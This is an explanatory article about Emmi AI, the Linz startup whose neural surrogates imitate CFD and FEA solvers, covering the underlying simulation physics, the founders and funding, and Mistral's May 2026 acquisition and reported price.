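# Emmi AI, the Austrian physics simulation company bought by Mistral

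## Engineering simulation and the neural models that imitate it

Emmi AI was a company in Linz, Austria, that trained neural networks to predict in seconds what engineering simulation software needs hours or days to compute, such as the airflow around a car. It started in 2024, and the French AI company Mistral bought it in May 2026, according to Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026).

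Engineers simulate a product to judge its design before anyone builds it. They describe the physics with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity such as pressure varies across space to how it changes over time. Hardly any real shape allows an exact solution, so a program called a solver computes an approximate one step by step. For gases and liquids, this is called computational fluid dynamics (CFD). Car makers have used CFD routinely since the 1990s, alongside wind tunnels, according to *DrivAerML* (Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues, 2024).

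### One car through the solver

DrivAerML is a public dataset of simulations of 500 variants of the DrivAer, a generic car body that researchers share as a test case. Emmi trained models on it. The dataset's documentation is detailed enough to follow one car from start to finish.

The work begins with a geometry file that describes the car's outer surface. The surface has to be watertight, with no gaps and no faces that cut through one another, because the solver needs a definite boundary between car and air. Raw design files often fail that test, and repairing them by hand can take weeks, as Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra (2025), in *Fluid Intelligence*, point out. (Johannes Brandstetter was a co-founder of Emmi.)

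Meshing software then divides the air around the car into a mesh of small cells. For the DrivAer, it generates about 160 million cells in under an hour. Seven thin layers of cells follow the bodywork, the innermost 0.75 mm thick, because the air slows to a standstill within millimetres of the surface. The mesh is also finer in the wake, under the floor and around the mirrors.

The engineer then sets the boundary conditions, which are the values at the edges of the region. Air enters at 38.9 m/s (140 km/h), and the wheels do not turn. The sides and top of the region act as frictionless walls. The floor exerts friction only from a line 2.3 m ahead of the front axle onward. This imitates the layer of slow air on the floor of the wind tunnel where the comparison measurements were taken.

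The solver, an adapted version of the open-source program OpenFOAM, stores a velocity and a pressure for every cell. At each time step, it adjusts these values until the mass and momentum passing through each cell's faces balance, then advances by a fifth of a millisecond. The run for the baseline car covered three seconds of simulated time, or about 15,000 steps. A typical run used 1,536 processor cores for around 40 hours.

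Turbulent air never settles, so engineers use an average over time. The run stopped once the statistical uncertainty in the average drag fell below a small margin. The simulation outputs a pressure and a velocity for every cell, and engineers extract the few numbers they need for a decision.

### The equations and the trouble with turbulence

The fastest air around the DrivAer moves at about 70 m/s, a fifth of the speed of sound. At such speeds air hardly compresses, and the solver can treat its density as constant. The motion then obeys the incompressible Navier-Stokes equations:

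ρ(∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and moment, p the pressure, ρ the density, μ the viscosity and f any outside force, such as gravity. The upper equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is mass times acceleration, per unit of volume, and the right side adds up the forces: the push from high pressure towards low, the friction between neighbouring parcels, and the outside force. The lower equation means that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it.

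The difficult term is (u·∇)u, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change. It describes how the fluid carries its own motion along. Where this effect far outweighs viscosity, the flow breaks up into eddies, and those into smaller eddies, until friction turns the energy of the smallest into heat. The Reynolds number compares the two effects. It is Re = UL/ν, where U is the speed, L is a typical length and ν is the viscosity divided by the density. For the DrivAer, with its wheelbase as L, Re is about 7.2 million.

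Direct numerical simulation (DNS) computes every eddy. If the smallest eddies halve in size, the mesh needs eight times as many cells and the run needs about twice as many time steps. *Fluid Intelligence* states that the required computation grows with the cube of the Reynolds number. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, derive an exponent of 2.91 for flow along a plate, so a tenfold increase in the Reynolds number requires about 800 times as much computation. Ashton and colleagues expected in 2024 that DNS of a full-size car would remain too computationally demanding for decades.

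Engineers therefore compute at most part of the turbulence and estimate the rest. Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes (RANS) methods estimate all of it and solve only for the time-averaged flow. Averaging introduces an unknown term into the equations, because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. If a wind alternates between 8 and 12 m/s, for example, the square of its mean speed is 100, but the mean of its squared speed is 104. The difference comes from the fluctuations, which the averaged equations do not determine. A turbulence model has to estimate their effect, most often by treating the eddies as if they made the fluid more viscous. RANS runs finish within a few hours, but they are unreliable where the flow separates, meaning that the air leaves the surface and swirls, as it can at the base of a rear window.

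Large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the big eddies as they move and models only those too small for the mesh. It handles separated flow much better. But next to the bodywork, even the big eddies are tiny. Resolving them there gives an exponent of 2.72 in Yang and Griffin's estimate, only slightly better than DNS. Replacing the innermost layer of air with a formula lowers the exponent to 1.14, though car makers did not yet use that variant routinely in 2024.

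When RANS was not good enough, engineers used a hybrid, with RANS where the air flows smoothly along the body and LES where it has separated. DrivAerML relies on this method. A hybrid run can easily use ten times the computing resources of a RANS run, and it takes from a night to a few days. Each of these choices changes the equations that the solver solves. *Fluid Intelligence* rightly emphasizes that industrial CFD therefore has no single set of equations for a neural network to learn.

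### Solids and grains

Finite element analysis (FEA) simulates how solid structures deform, heat up or break. The software divides the part itself into small elements, which meet at points called nodes, and solves for how far each node moves. Simple formulas fill in the movement inside each element. The solver uses them to calculate how far the material stretches, and a material law converts the stretch into internal force, which has to balance the load at every node. For small elastic deformations, this produces one large system of linear equations. In a crash, the metal folds and touches itself, so the stiffness of the structure keeps changing and the solver has to advance in very short time steps. Heat simulations work similarly but solve for temperature instead of movement. Mistral AI's *Introducing physics AI at Mistral* (2026) describes the same routine for FEA as for CFD, in which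 engineers prepare the geometry, mesh it, set the boundary conditions, queue for the cluster and wait.

Engineers use particle simulation for powders, pellets and gravel. In the discrete element method (DEM), the solver tracks every grain as a separate body. At each step it finds the grains that touch, computes the contact force from how hard they press and slide against each other, and moves each grain by Newton's second law. If air or liquid flows between the grains, DEM runs together with CFD and the two exchange forces. In smoothed particle hydrodynamics, moving particles represent the liquid itself and carry its mass and velocity. The solver needs no mesh, so the method suits splashing surfaces and moving parts. However, Ashton and colleagues note in *Fluid Intelligence* that it often needs a much larger number of particles to capture the thin layer of fluid next to a wall.

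### Two measures: drag coefficient and relative L2 error

Air acts on a car through pressure and friction, and the solver sums both over the whole surface to get the force. To compare cars of different size at different speeds, engineers convert the part of the force that points along the flow into the drag coefficient:

C = 2F / (ρv²A)

F is the drag force, ρ the density of the air, v the speed and A the frontal area. For example, if a car with a frontal area of 2.2 m² experiences 600 N of drag at 140 km/h (38.9 m/s) in air of 1.2 kg/m³, then C = 1,200 / (1.2 × 1,512 × 2.2), or about 0.30. Aerodynamicists work in steps of 0.001, called drag counts.

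A drag coefficient is one number per car. To judge a prediction of a whole field, such as the pressure at every point of the surface, researchers use the relative L2 error. They square the error at each point, add up the squares and take the root, then divide by the same quantity for the true field:

relative L2 error = √Σ(predicted − true)² / √Σ(true)²

Suppose the true pressures at three points are 100, −200 and 200 pascals, and a model predicts 110, −180 and 220. The errors are 10, 20 and 20, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 30. The same calculation for the true pressures gives 300. The relative L2 error is 30 divided by 300, which is 0.10, or 10%.

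The measure does not show whether the error is spread out or concentrated in one place. A model that was exact at two of the points and wrong by 30 pascals at the third would also score 0.10. The score also depends on where the scale begins. Adding 1,000 pascals to every true and predicted value in the example leaves the errors unchanged but lowers the score to below 0.02, so comparisons are safe only for the same quantity in the same dataset. A small field error also does not guarantee an accurate drag coefficient, because errors may cancel or add up when summed over the surface.

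### How a neural surrogate learns from a solver

A neural surrogate is a neural network trained on solver results to predict what the solver would return for a new case. Emmi and Mistral use the term "physics AI" for these networks and the products they build on them.

Training needs a set of finished simulations. The network receives the geometry of one car, and the boundary conditions if they vary, and predicts the pressure or velocity at a sample of points. A loss function, typically the mean squared difference from the solver's values, measures the prediction's error. An optimiser then shifts each of the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps repeat many thousands of times over all the cars in the set. Researchers then test the network on cars they kept out of training.

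According to *Fluid Intelligence*, a training step can use 100,000 points instead of a full mesh, and a single DrivAerML car yields about 1,000 such samples. However, these samples all show the same car, and Ashton and colleagues consider variety in the inputs a primary factor for a surrogate that has to handle new shapes.

After training, the network makes a prediction in one pass, often in under a second. Many surrogates start from the surface alone and don't need a mesh of the surrounding air. This procedure need not include the Navier-Stokes equations. Physics-informed neural networks add them to the loss, but as of late 2025 nobody had made that work for problems as large as the airflow around a car. Mistral AI still uses conventional solvers for verification and unusual cases.

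An ordinary neural network maps one list of fixed length to another. Simulation data fit this format badly because each car's mesh has a different number of cells in different places. A neural operator instead maps one function to another, where a function has a value at every point in space. For example, it can map the shape of a car to the pressure around it. *Neural Operator* (2021), an early and long account of the idea, describes networks that use the same weights no matter how finely the functions are sampled.

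The basic layer, as Azizzadenesheli, Kovachki and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Operators for Accelerating Scientific Simulations and Design*, present it, computes the output at a point x as a weighted sum over the input points yᵢ:

∫ κ(x, y) a(y) dy ≈ Σᵢ κ(x, yᵢ) a(yᵢ) Δyᵢ

The input function is a, and Δyᵢ is the small piece of space that belongs to point yᵢ. The network learns the kernel κ, which sets how much the input at yᵢ counts toward the output at x. Since x need not be a point on the training mesh, a user can request a value anywhere. With more input points, the sum approaches the integral. But if the training simulations were too coarse to show small eddies, the network had no data on them, and Azizzadenesheli and colleagues concede that the error at those finer scales will not vanish.

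Attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, is a sum of this type whose kernel depends on the input. *NeuralCFD* (Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Emmi, builds its surrogate from attention. The network computes three vectors for each point: a query, a key and a value. To update a point, it takes the dot product of that point's query with the key of every point, which gives a score for each pair, and divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one; scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The point's new content is the weighted average of all the values. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

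This lets a point in the wake draw directly on information from a mirror two metres upstream. But every point needs a score with every other, so n points require n² scores. Each layer of the network therefore computes a million scores for 1,000 points, and about 77 trillion for the 8.8 million surface cells of one DrivAerML car. Cross-attention takes the queries from one set of points and the keys and values from another, so the number of scores is the product of the two sets' sizes, and one set can be small. Emmi's designs rely heavily on reductions of this kind.

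### The solver's errors carry over

A surrogate learns to imitate its solver, including the solver's errors. *Fluid Intelligence* states that the surrogate's distance from reality is at most its distance from the solver plus the solver's distance from reality. A larger network and more training data reduce the surrogate's distance from the solver, but not the solver's distance from reality. The two errors may cancel in a single case, but nobody can count on that.

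The difference between the solver's results and physical measurements is known for DrivAerML, because Ashton and colleagues simulated two versions of the car that Ford engineers had measured in a wind tunnel. One version had small air deflectors in front of the wheels.

| Drag coefficient | Wind tunnel | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Without deflectors | 0.255 | 0.274 |
| With deflectors | 0.242 | 0.267 |
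| Effect of the deflectors | −0.013 | −0.007 |

The solver overestimated the drag by about 7% and predicted roughly half of the deflectors' benefit. A surrogate that copied it perfectly would make the same errors, but would show zero error when tested against other runs of that solver. Some of the discrepancy may come from the comparison, since the solver simulated an open road and the wind tunnel has structures close to the car's wake. All the eddy-resolving simulations of the same car that other groups had submitted to an industry workshop also overestimated the drag. The solver's error in the deflectors' effect was six counts, which is within the tolerance that United Nations rules set for certifying cars by simulation, but manufacturers want such differences predicted to within one or two counts.

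A solver's settings matter as well as its accuracy. DrivAerNet++, another public dataset based on the DrivAer, has 8,000 simulations to DrivAerML's roughly 500, but it uses RANS, a mesh of 23 million cells and rotating wheels. The drag coefficients in the two datasets overlap only partly, even for the same body type, and Ashton and colleagues doubt that a network trained on both together would make better predictions for such a car.

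## Who founded Emmi AI and who paid for it

The research behind Emmi AI began more than a year before the company was founded. In October 2023, the physicist Johannes Brandstetter started a group called "AI for data-driven simulations" at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU). Four months later, he also became head of simulation research at NXAI, a new private AI lab in the same city. Emmi grew out of the NXAI group, and NXAI became one of its shareholders.

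### NXAI and its owners

At first, simulation was a side interest for NXAI. Its main purpose was to commercialize xLSTM, a language model design by Sepp Hochreiter, who directs JKU's Institute for Machine Learning. In 1991, Hochreiter had invented long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that remained the leading method for speech and text until 2017. He wanted xLSTM to challenge transformers, which had replaced LSTM. According to *AI Made in Europe*, JKU's announcement of the new lab, the computation in xLSTM grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The announcement mentions simulation in only one sentence, which says NXAI would also study deep learning methods that could speed up simulations of complex dynamic systems.

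In the summer of 2023, Hochreiter presented xLSTM to 25 industry representatives at a hotel in the Arlberg mountains and called for more than €100 million, according to Hannover Messe's *Millions for XLSTM* (2024). The guests were impressed, but none wanted to commit to open-ended funding. One represented the Austrian industrial group Pierer, which later put in what Hannover Messe calls "many millions".

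At the start, Pierer Digital Holding and Netural X each owned 37% of NXAI and Hochreiter owned 26%, according to CEE Legal Matters' *BPV Huegel Advises Josef Hochreiter on Establishing NXAI*. Netural X sets up start-ups and helps to run them, and its chief executive, Albert Ortig, also ran NXAI. That left no shares for JKU, but the university had a research agreement with NXAI, and Hochreiter expected the company to help pay for the computing capacity he needed for his work on xLSTM.

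Invest in Austria's *NXAI* (2024) dates the company to early 2024. December 2023 is more likely, because JKU, a partner in the project, gives that month and Hannover Messe, writing in February 2024, says the company was founded shortly before Christmas.

### Brandstetter's two jobs in Linz

Brandstetter comes from Schärding in Upper Austria. He studied physics in Vienna and wrote his doctoral dissertation at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, according to JKU's *Goodbye, Amsterdam*, an interview from the time of his return. On his website, Brandstetter writes that he worked on CMS, one of CERN's large experiments, and co-authored papers on the Higgs boson before switching to machine learning in 2018 and joining Hochreiter's group for two and a half years. By his account, he lived in Amsterdam from 2021 to 2023, first as a member of Max Welling's machine learning lab and then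 as a researcher at Microsoft. There he began to train neural surrogates for partial differential equations and moved on to larger problems, including the weather.

The weather work led fairly directly to Emmi. A conventional forecast is also a simulation of a moving fluid, and Brandstetter told JKU that climate and industrial simulations "are not as different as one might think". On his website he complained that industry uses thousands of hours of computing every day to simulate turbulence, air flow and heat transfer. Each needs its own specialised software, and engineers have to rerun the whole simulation whenever a parameter changes. He wanted to replace much of this with trained networks, and to do so in Linz because of the industry there. JKU had offered him a tenure-track post before he left for Amsterdam and had kept it open.

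Emmi AI overstates Brandstetter's career on its *About us* page. It credits him as a co-architect of Aurora, which it calls the world's first AI foundation model for weather forecasting. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. But in October 2023 Brandstetter had presented an earlier model he helped develop, ClimaX, and the title of that paper describes it as a foundation model for weather and climate. Emmi also claims on the page that it solves "the actual physics" while others approximate, which cannot be right because a neural surrogate is an approximation of a solver. The page is a reasonable source for names, roles and dates, but not for rankings.

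From February 2024 Brandstetter worked for both JKU and NXAI, and the most important research later credited to Emmi dates from that year. In October 2024, a computer science bibliography's list of his publications already included *Universal Physics Transformers*, which describes the design (UPT) that Emmi's later models are based on. The list also included JAX-SPH, a framework for smoothed particle hydrodynamics, the particle method for liquids. Emmi's own timeline starts in 2024 with the words "Founded with breakthrough technology", but the basic design of that technology was public before the company existed and dates from Brandstetter's time at the university and NXAI.

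### The spin-out and the founding date

By late 2024, the simulation group was ahead of the rest of NXAI commercially. In an interview that Invest in Austria published on 12 November, Ortig said NXAI was already working on simulation with industrial customers, while its first 7-billion-parameter xLSTM model was still a few weeks from release. NXAI also hoped to raise around €100 million by the start of 2025. Ortig did not indicate that the simulation group was about to leave.

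Three weeks later it had a company of its own. The *Imprint*, the legal notice on Emmi AI's website, says that Emmi AI GmbH, an Austrian limited liability company, was established by a declaration dated 4 December 2024. It also gives the company's registration number at the regional court in Linz. Invest in Austria and Leaders League's *Mistral AI acquires Emmi AI in landmark Austrian deep-tech exit* (2026) also give December as the founding month. Other sources, including the company's lawyers and its press page, give only the year.

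Regular work seems to have started a little later. Johannes Brandstetter's profile on The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists him as leaving NXAI for Emmi in February 2025, and Emmi dates its first contracts with large companies to early 2025. The founders named the company after Emmy Noether, the mathematician who connected the symmetries of physical laws with conserved quantities such as energy.

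NXAI kept some of the shares in Emmi after Emmi's team left to form a separate company. CEE Legal Matters' *Dorda and Oberhammer Advise on Emmi AI's EUR 15 Million Seed Financing* lists the law firm Oberhammer as adviser to "Emmi AI shareholder NXAI", and cites the firm as saying that Emmi came out of NXAI's AI4Simulation research group. NXAI evidently remained a shareholder until the sale to Mistral in 2026. In its announcement of that deal, DORDA, the law firm for Emmi and its founders, names two other firms that advised NXAI on the sellers' side. Neither announcement gives the size of NXAI's stake, so it is unclear how much of Emmi belonged indirectly to Hochreiter, Pierer and Netural X.

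Invest in Austria calls Emmi a spin-off of both JKU and NXAI. This fairly describes where the people and ideas came from, and Brandstetter kept his post at the university, but JKU probably did not own a stake in the company. DORDA's list of advisers on the sellers' side covers the company, its founders, NXAI and the four main investors, but no university. JKU could still have held a stake, because the list also omits the smaller investors.

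The split let investors fund the simulation work without also funding xLSTM. The two projects had little in common technically by then, since Emmi built its models on transformers, the design that Hochreiter hoped to replace.

### Dennis Just and Miks Mikelsons

Brandstetter names two co-founders, Dennis Just and Miks Mikelsons, neither of whom came from simulation research. Brandstetter became chief scientist and Just became chief executive. Mikelsons became chief operating officer, responsible for day-to-day operations and delivering projects to customers.

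Just had spent most of his career at young software companies, many of them Swiss. According to The Org's *Dennis Just*, he studied economics and engineering at the Technical University of Berlin until 2011, then held management jobs at DeinDeal and Numbrs. He founded Knip, an insurance app, in 2013 and ran it until 2017. He was chief executive of Smallpdf, which makes tools for editing PDF files, from 2019 to 2023, then interim operating and finance chief at the software company Lokalise. Swisspreneur's *Building a Landmark European AI Exit in 18 Months* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview with Just, also calls him a founder of Smallpdf. The Org is more likely to be right, because it lists him as founder and chief executive of Knip but only as chief executive of Smallpdf.

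Mikelsons is Latvian and lives in Lithuania. Like Just, he had worked for Lokalise, a Latvian company, according to bne IntelliNews' *French AI giant acquires startup co-founded by Latvian entrepreneur* (2026).

In May 2025, Emmi AI's imprint listed Just as the only managing director, the person who legally represents an Austrian limited company. By January 2026, it listed all three founders as managing directors.

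### The seed round of April 2025

In April 2025, four months after its founding, Emmi raised €15 million in a seed round, which is usually a young company's first large investment and gives investors shares in return. The venture capital firms 3VC, Speedinvest, Serena and PUSH led the round. CEE Legal Matters reports that other venture investors also took part but doesn't name them. Emmi planned to use the money to hire more engineers and researchers, develop its real-time simulation platform and expand into more industries, according to Tech.eu's *Austria’s Emmi AI raises €15M to bring real-time AI simulations*.

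The Org lists Just, Emmi's chief executive, as a venture partner since 2022 at 3VC, one of the company's four investors. Such ties are common in venture capital and do not make the investment a bad one. But 3VC's praise for Emmi, which Tech.eu quotes at length, came from a firm that knew Just well and had money in the company. The other three firms' investments are somewhat better evidence that outsiders found the plan convincing.

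According to Swisspreneur's notes, Emmi was already profitable when it raised the money, and the round let the team invest in its technology without constantly worrying about running out of cash. Profit within four months would be unusual for a research company, but less surprising if Emmi inherited some of the industrial work that NXAI's simulation group was doing in November 2024. Such a transfer is plausible but undocumented. The profitability claim comes from an interview with Just, and there are no published accounts to check it against. Even if the claim is true, a small team with a few early contracts can be profitable briefly without having a lasting business.

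DORDA called the deal "by far the largest" seed round that Austrian venture capital had ever seen. Emmi, Tech.eu and Invest in Austria made much the same claim, but all four may well be relying on a single source. Emmi had an obvious interest in the claim, DORDA had worked on the deal, and the other two give no sign that they checked it. None of them gives a ranking or names the previous record holder, so readers can't test the claim from these sources. A ranking would also depend on what counts as a seed round, because companies choose that label themselves.

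Emmi and its lawyers described the round as the largest Austrian seed investment up to April 2025. That does not make it Austria's largest funding round of 2025, a claim found in none of these sources. More mature companies usually raise larger sums in later rounds, and eight months of the year remained.

### Staff, markets and the office in Linz

Within about a year, Emmi AI had grown to more than 30 people. Its press page listed "30+ people across 8 locations, 11 nationalities". *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (2026), published by Latvia's investment agency LIAA, reproduces the May 2026 announcement of the sale, which also gives more than 30 researchers and engineers. Invest in Austria says around 35. Some of the staff had come from JKU, Oxford and Harvard.

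They worked mainly in Austria, Germany and Lithuania, where the founders were also based (Brandstetter in Linz, Just in Berlin and Mikelsons in Lithuania). The company was still hiring senior people shortly before the sale. In January, Emmi AI (2026) announced that Dominik Nuss would take over the engineering organisation as the company tried to serve more large customers and work with makers of simulation software.

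Emmi said that it served the car, aerospace, energy and semiconductor industries, though these were its target markets and the list does not show how many customers it had in each. Its legal notice states a broader purpose, which covers optimising product designs and industrial processes and providing platforms and services for industry. The company also wanted to build reference models for whole branches of industry, such as electrical transformers and injection moulding, so that a new customer would not have to pay for a large set of simulations first.

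Emmi AI is based in Linz. Its legal notice gives its registered office and street address there, and its press page lists Linz as its headquarters. Some sources wrongly place the company in Vienna. Tech.eu's funding database, for example, still listed Vienna in November 2026, although Tech.eu's own article on the seed round calls the company "Linz-based".

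## The sale to Mistral in May 2026

On 19 May 2026, about seventeen months after its founding, Emmi announced that Mistral was buying it. Mistral, which started in Paris in 2023, develops large language models that customers can adapt and run on their own machines. Invest in Austria put Mistral's value that week at around €12 billion.

### What the companies announced

Emmi AI's three founders and more than 30 researchers and engineers would join Mistral's Science and Applied AI teams by the end of the month, according to Emmi AI (2026). Linz would become an official Mistral office, alongside Paris, London, Amsterdam, Munich, San Francisco and Singapore. Mistral would also hire more people in Austria, Germany and Lithuania, where Emmi's staff already worked. Invest in Austria reported that Brandstetter became Vice President, AI for Science. The announcements give no new titles for Just and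 Mikelsons.

The promise about Linz includes no number of jobs or minimum period, and there is no firmer public commitment. The promise does not appear in *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026), the statement on Mistral AI's website. The omission is probably just editing, because Mistral presumably approved Emmi's version, which quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample.

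### Signing and closing

A company sale usually has two legal dates, signing and closing. At signing, the buyer and sellers commit to a contract, the "definitive agreement", which sets the price and any conditions. The sellers still own the company until closing, when, once the conditions are met, the buyer pays and receives the shares. Closing can come minutes after signing or many months later, for instance if a competition authority has to approve the deal first.

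The sale was announced on Tuesday, 19 May. The release that LIAA reproduced carries that date and describes the agreement as announced "today", and Emmi and the investors' lawyers published their announcements the same day. Mistral's page about its summit gives the date as 22 May, which must be wrong, because the news was three days old by then. Mistral did not post a statement on its website until Saturday, 23 May. It wrote there that it had entered into the agreement "this week", which, taken literally, means the signing took place on the Monday or the Tuesday.

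None of the parties' announcements gives a closing date. Schoenherr, the investors' law firm, wrote in its press release *Austria* (2026) that the staff would move to Mistral "following closing". DORDA, which acted for the founders, wrote "upon closing". Both companies expected the staff to move in May, so they must have expected to close by the end of that month.

It is less certain that they kept to the plan. On 23 June the Austrian newspaper Kurier wrote about the sale as already complete. A month later Austria's economy ministry still described Emmi as a company with more than 30 employees and Brandstetter as its chief scientist, but the deal could have closed by then, since buyers often keep an acquired company running as a subsidiary. Late May is the best estimate for when the sale closed. The Austrian company register, which records who owns a limited company, could settle the question.

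### What the press reported about the price

Neither company disclosed a price. Invest in Austria cites unnamed insiders who put it in the hundreds of millions. Startupbusiness' *European AI hub*, which draws on the Austrian broadcaster ORF, reports the same rumour and adds that Mistral was expected to pay mostly in its own shares.

French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* cites sources who valued the deal at "close to €300M" in cash and stock, although its headline implies more than €300 million. It also places Emmi in Vienna, so its details need some caution. *Investor über KI*, an interview by Dax (2026) for Kurier, gives a rumoured figure of €330 million. None of these reports names a source, and some may rely on the same people.

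The interview itself contains somewhat better evidence. Dax was talking to Oliver Holle, chief executive of Speedinvest, one of Emmi's four main investors, who was in a position to know the price. Speedinvest had also just sold its stake in Ona, a German company that OpenAI bought. When Dax said each sale had reportedly fetched several hundred million euros, Holle did not correct him. He called the sums really large and said it was up to the buyers to publish them. Holle had reason to make the sales look successful and was discussing both at once, so his answer is weak support for €330 million in particular but fair support for the order of magnitude. The claim by Schoenherr, which worked on the contract, that the sale was one of the largest exits ever by an Austrian start-up is also fair support for the order of magnitude.

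Press reports of a purchase price can be far off, as Mistral's next acquisition shows. In September 2026 it bought Pimento, a Paris company that generates advertising images. One press report put the price at about €3.8 million, while another, based on documents, put it at €12.7 million in cash and shares (Dina, 2026, *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*). The lower figure may leave out the shares.

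Payment in shares causes a second problem, because Mistral's shares do not trade on an exchange and their value depends on the latest funding round. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral*, reports that the company raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier. The newer valuation includes the €3 billion, so the existing shares were worth more than €18 billion. If Mistral had issued few other shares during the year, each share had gained at least 54% in value.

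If, for example, Mistral paid €100 million in cash and €200 million in shares at the older valuation, the shares would have been worth over €300 million by September, and the whole package over €400 million. Two people could then correctly quote very different prices for the same contract, depending on which valuation they used. "Around €300 million" is therefore a reasonable estimate for May, but not an established price.

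### Why nobody outside can work out the investors' return

Emmi had raised €15 million in its seed round, and it is tempting to divide €300 million by that and conclude that the investors made twenty times their money. That would only be true if they had owned the entire company. An investor's multiple is

multiple = (share of the company at the sale × price) / amount invested

and the parties have published none of the three quantities on the right for any investor. If the seed investors together had paid their €15 million for 20% of Emmi and still held all of it, a price of €300 million would have brought them €60 million, or four times their money. With 30%, it would have been six times. Both percentages are invented. The real one depends on how the founders, NXAI, the staff and the investors divided the company between them.

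The return also depends on the contracts, because venture investors often negotiate a right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. Any part of the return that came in Mistral shares is only a paper gain until the holders can sell them.

### Why Mistral wanted a simulation company

Mistral AI said it bought Emmi AI mainly to strengthen its position with industrial companies and to enable its models to handle physics. The second aim included building agents for engineers, meaning language models that operate engineering software by themselves. Lample also spoke of digital twins, computer models of a machine or plant that follow the real one as it runs.

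Neural surrogates are useful to agents that improve designs, because an agent has to propose a shape, check the result and propose another. A typical DrivAerML run takes 40 hours on a cluster, so 100 attempts in a row would take more than five months. A surrogate that predicts each result within seconds cuts the waiting time to minutes. However, the accuracy of those predictions limits how good the agent's designs can be, and the agent will tend to move towards shapes unlike those in the training data, where the predictions are least reliable.

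Mistral AI also mentioned "unique industrial data". A surrogate would train on simulations that manufacturers keep private. A supplier that already works inside these companies is more likely to get access than a start-up of 30 people.

Mistral had industrial customers for Emmi's technology. The Decoder's *Mistral AI acquires Viennese physical AI startup Emmi AI* lists the chip equipment maker ASML, the car maker Stellantis and the utility Veolia, for which Mistral builds systems that detect production defects or control robotic arms. Nine days after the Emmi announcement, Airbus (2026) announced a partnership with Mistral that covers everything from initial aircraft design to onboard systems. Such partnerships take time to negotiate, so Mistral very likely knew during the Emmi talks that it was close to a deal with a large aerospace customer. Mistral also has customers outside industry,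 such as the bank HSBC, one of the more than 125 enterprise clients that SiliconANGLE reports.

ASML was a shareholder as well as a customer. It led Mistral's previous funding round, and W.Media's *Mistral AI raises €3 billion in record European tech funding round* lists it among the investors that returned in September. ASML makes chip machinery, so it has plenty of physics to simulate. However, the announcements repeatedly mention semiconductors but never ASML, so whether it influenced the purchase is a guess.

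Emmi was Mistral's second acquisition. The first, in February 2026, was Koyeb, a Paris cloud company whose customers can run software without managing servers. French Tech Journal gives an estimated value of €24.3 million for Koyeb, about a twelfth of the figure it reports for Emmi. Invest in Austria says Mistral aims to grow from a developer of language models into a broad AI and infrastructure group, and both purchases fit that aim. Koyeb added to Mistral's infrastructure. French Tech Journal interprets the Emmi purchase as a bet that simulating the physical world would be easier to defend against competitors than language models alone.

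A price of €300 million would have been about 2.6% of Mistral's value at the time, which is affordable but not trivial. It equals roughly four months of revenue at the $80 million a month that, according to SiliconANGLE, Mistral hoped to reach by the end of 2026.

The September funding round came less than four months after the purchase. Samsung led it with the private equity firm PSG and the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose backers include the European Commission. Mistral called it the largest equity round by a European technology company. The money came too late for a closing in May, which may be one reason so much of the reported price was in shares. Cornelißen points out that industrial groups led Mistral's last two rounds. Such investors would probably have welcomed a physics team, though Mistral has not said that it bought Emmi with the round in mind.

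### Why Emmi sold after a year

Emmi announced the sale thirteen months after its seed round. The founders publicly presented the deal as a chance to work on a larger scale. Brandstetter said that, as part of Mistral, the team could "revolutionize core R&D". According to Startupbusiness, he also expected Mistral to become the first major AI laboratory for production and engineering. Founders say similar things about almost every acquisition, so these statements explain little about the decision to sell.

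Holle told Dax that Emmi and Ona were both preparing their next large funding round. He said industrial buyers tend to get in touch at that point because they know the company will cost much more afterwards. This explains Mistral's timing. Emmi's shareholders had to choose between a definite offer and the hope of a higher price later. Holle also said that the market had not held so much capital for a long time and that part of him expected a bust after the boom, an expectation that gives an investor some reason to sell early.

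On the available evidence, Emmi more likely sold because it received a good offer than because it lacked funds. Holle said Europe had far too few investors for large growth rounds, but that start-ups could raise the money in America, Asia or the Arab world and always had alternatives to a sale. According to Just, Emmi was already profitable at the time of its seed round. Neither is a neutral witness, and dependence on foreign money may still have made the offer more attractive.

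### Reactions in Austria

Officials treated the sale as a success. Elisabeth Zehetner, the State Secretary responsible for start-ups, said it showed "that Austria has what it takes in deep tech", according to Invest in Austria. Deep tech refers to companies that grow out of scientific research. She argued that Austria was gaining a European centre for industrial AI, rather than merely selling a start-up, but said the benefit to the region depended on the expertise, the team and the growth prospects staying there.

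There are good reasons for her view. Emmi's product depends on a few dozen specialists, and an office in Linz keeps at least some of them near the university where Brandstetter teaches. Industriemagazin's *Mistral AI* stressed that Mistral's next acquisition was in Linz and not in Silicon Valley. Founders and early staff who have sold one company may also start or fund others, although it will take years to see whether they do.

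The sale also raises a concern about control. Once the deal closed, Paris-based Mistral had the final say on Emmi's research, prices and hiring, and was entitled to most of any future growth in its value. Former shareholders who took Mistral shares keep a small part of that growth. Dax put a broader version of this objection to Holle, asking whether Europe was building suppliers rather than champions. Holle replied that he would not bet much on further big makers of language models, but that global leaders could still emerge in other fields of AI, including physical processes. That is an odd defence from someone who had just sold a stake in a company working in that field. By his own argument, Emmi could become a global leader, but it can now do so only as part of Mistral.

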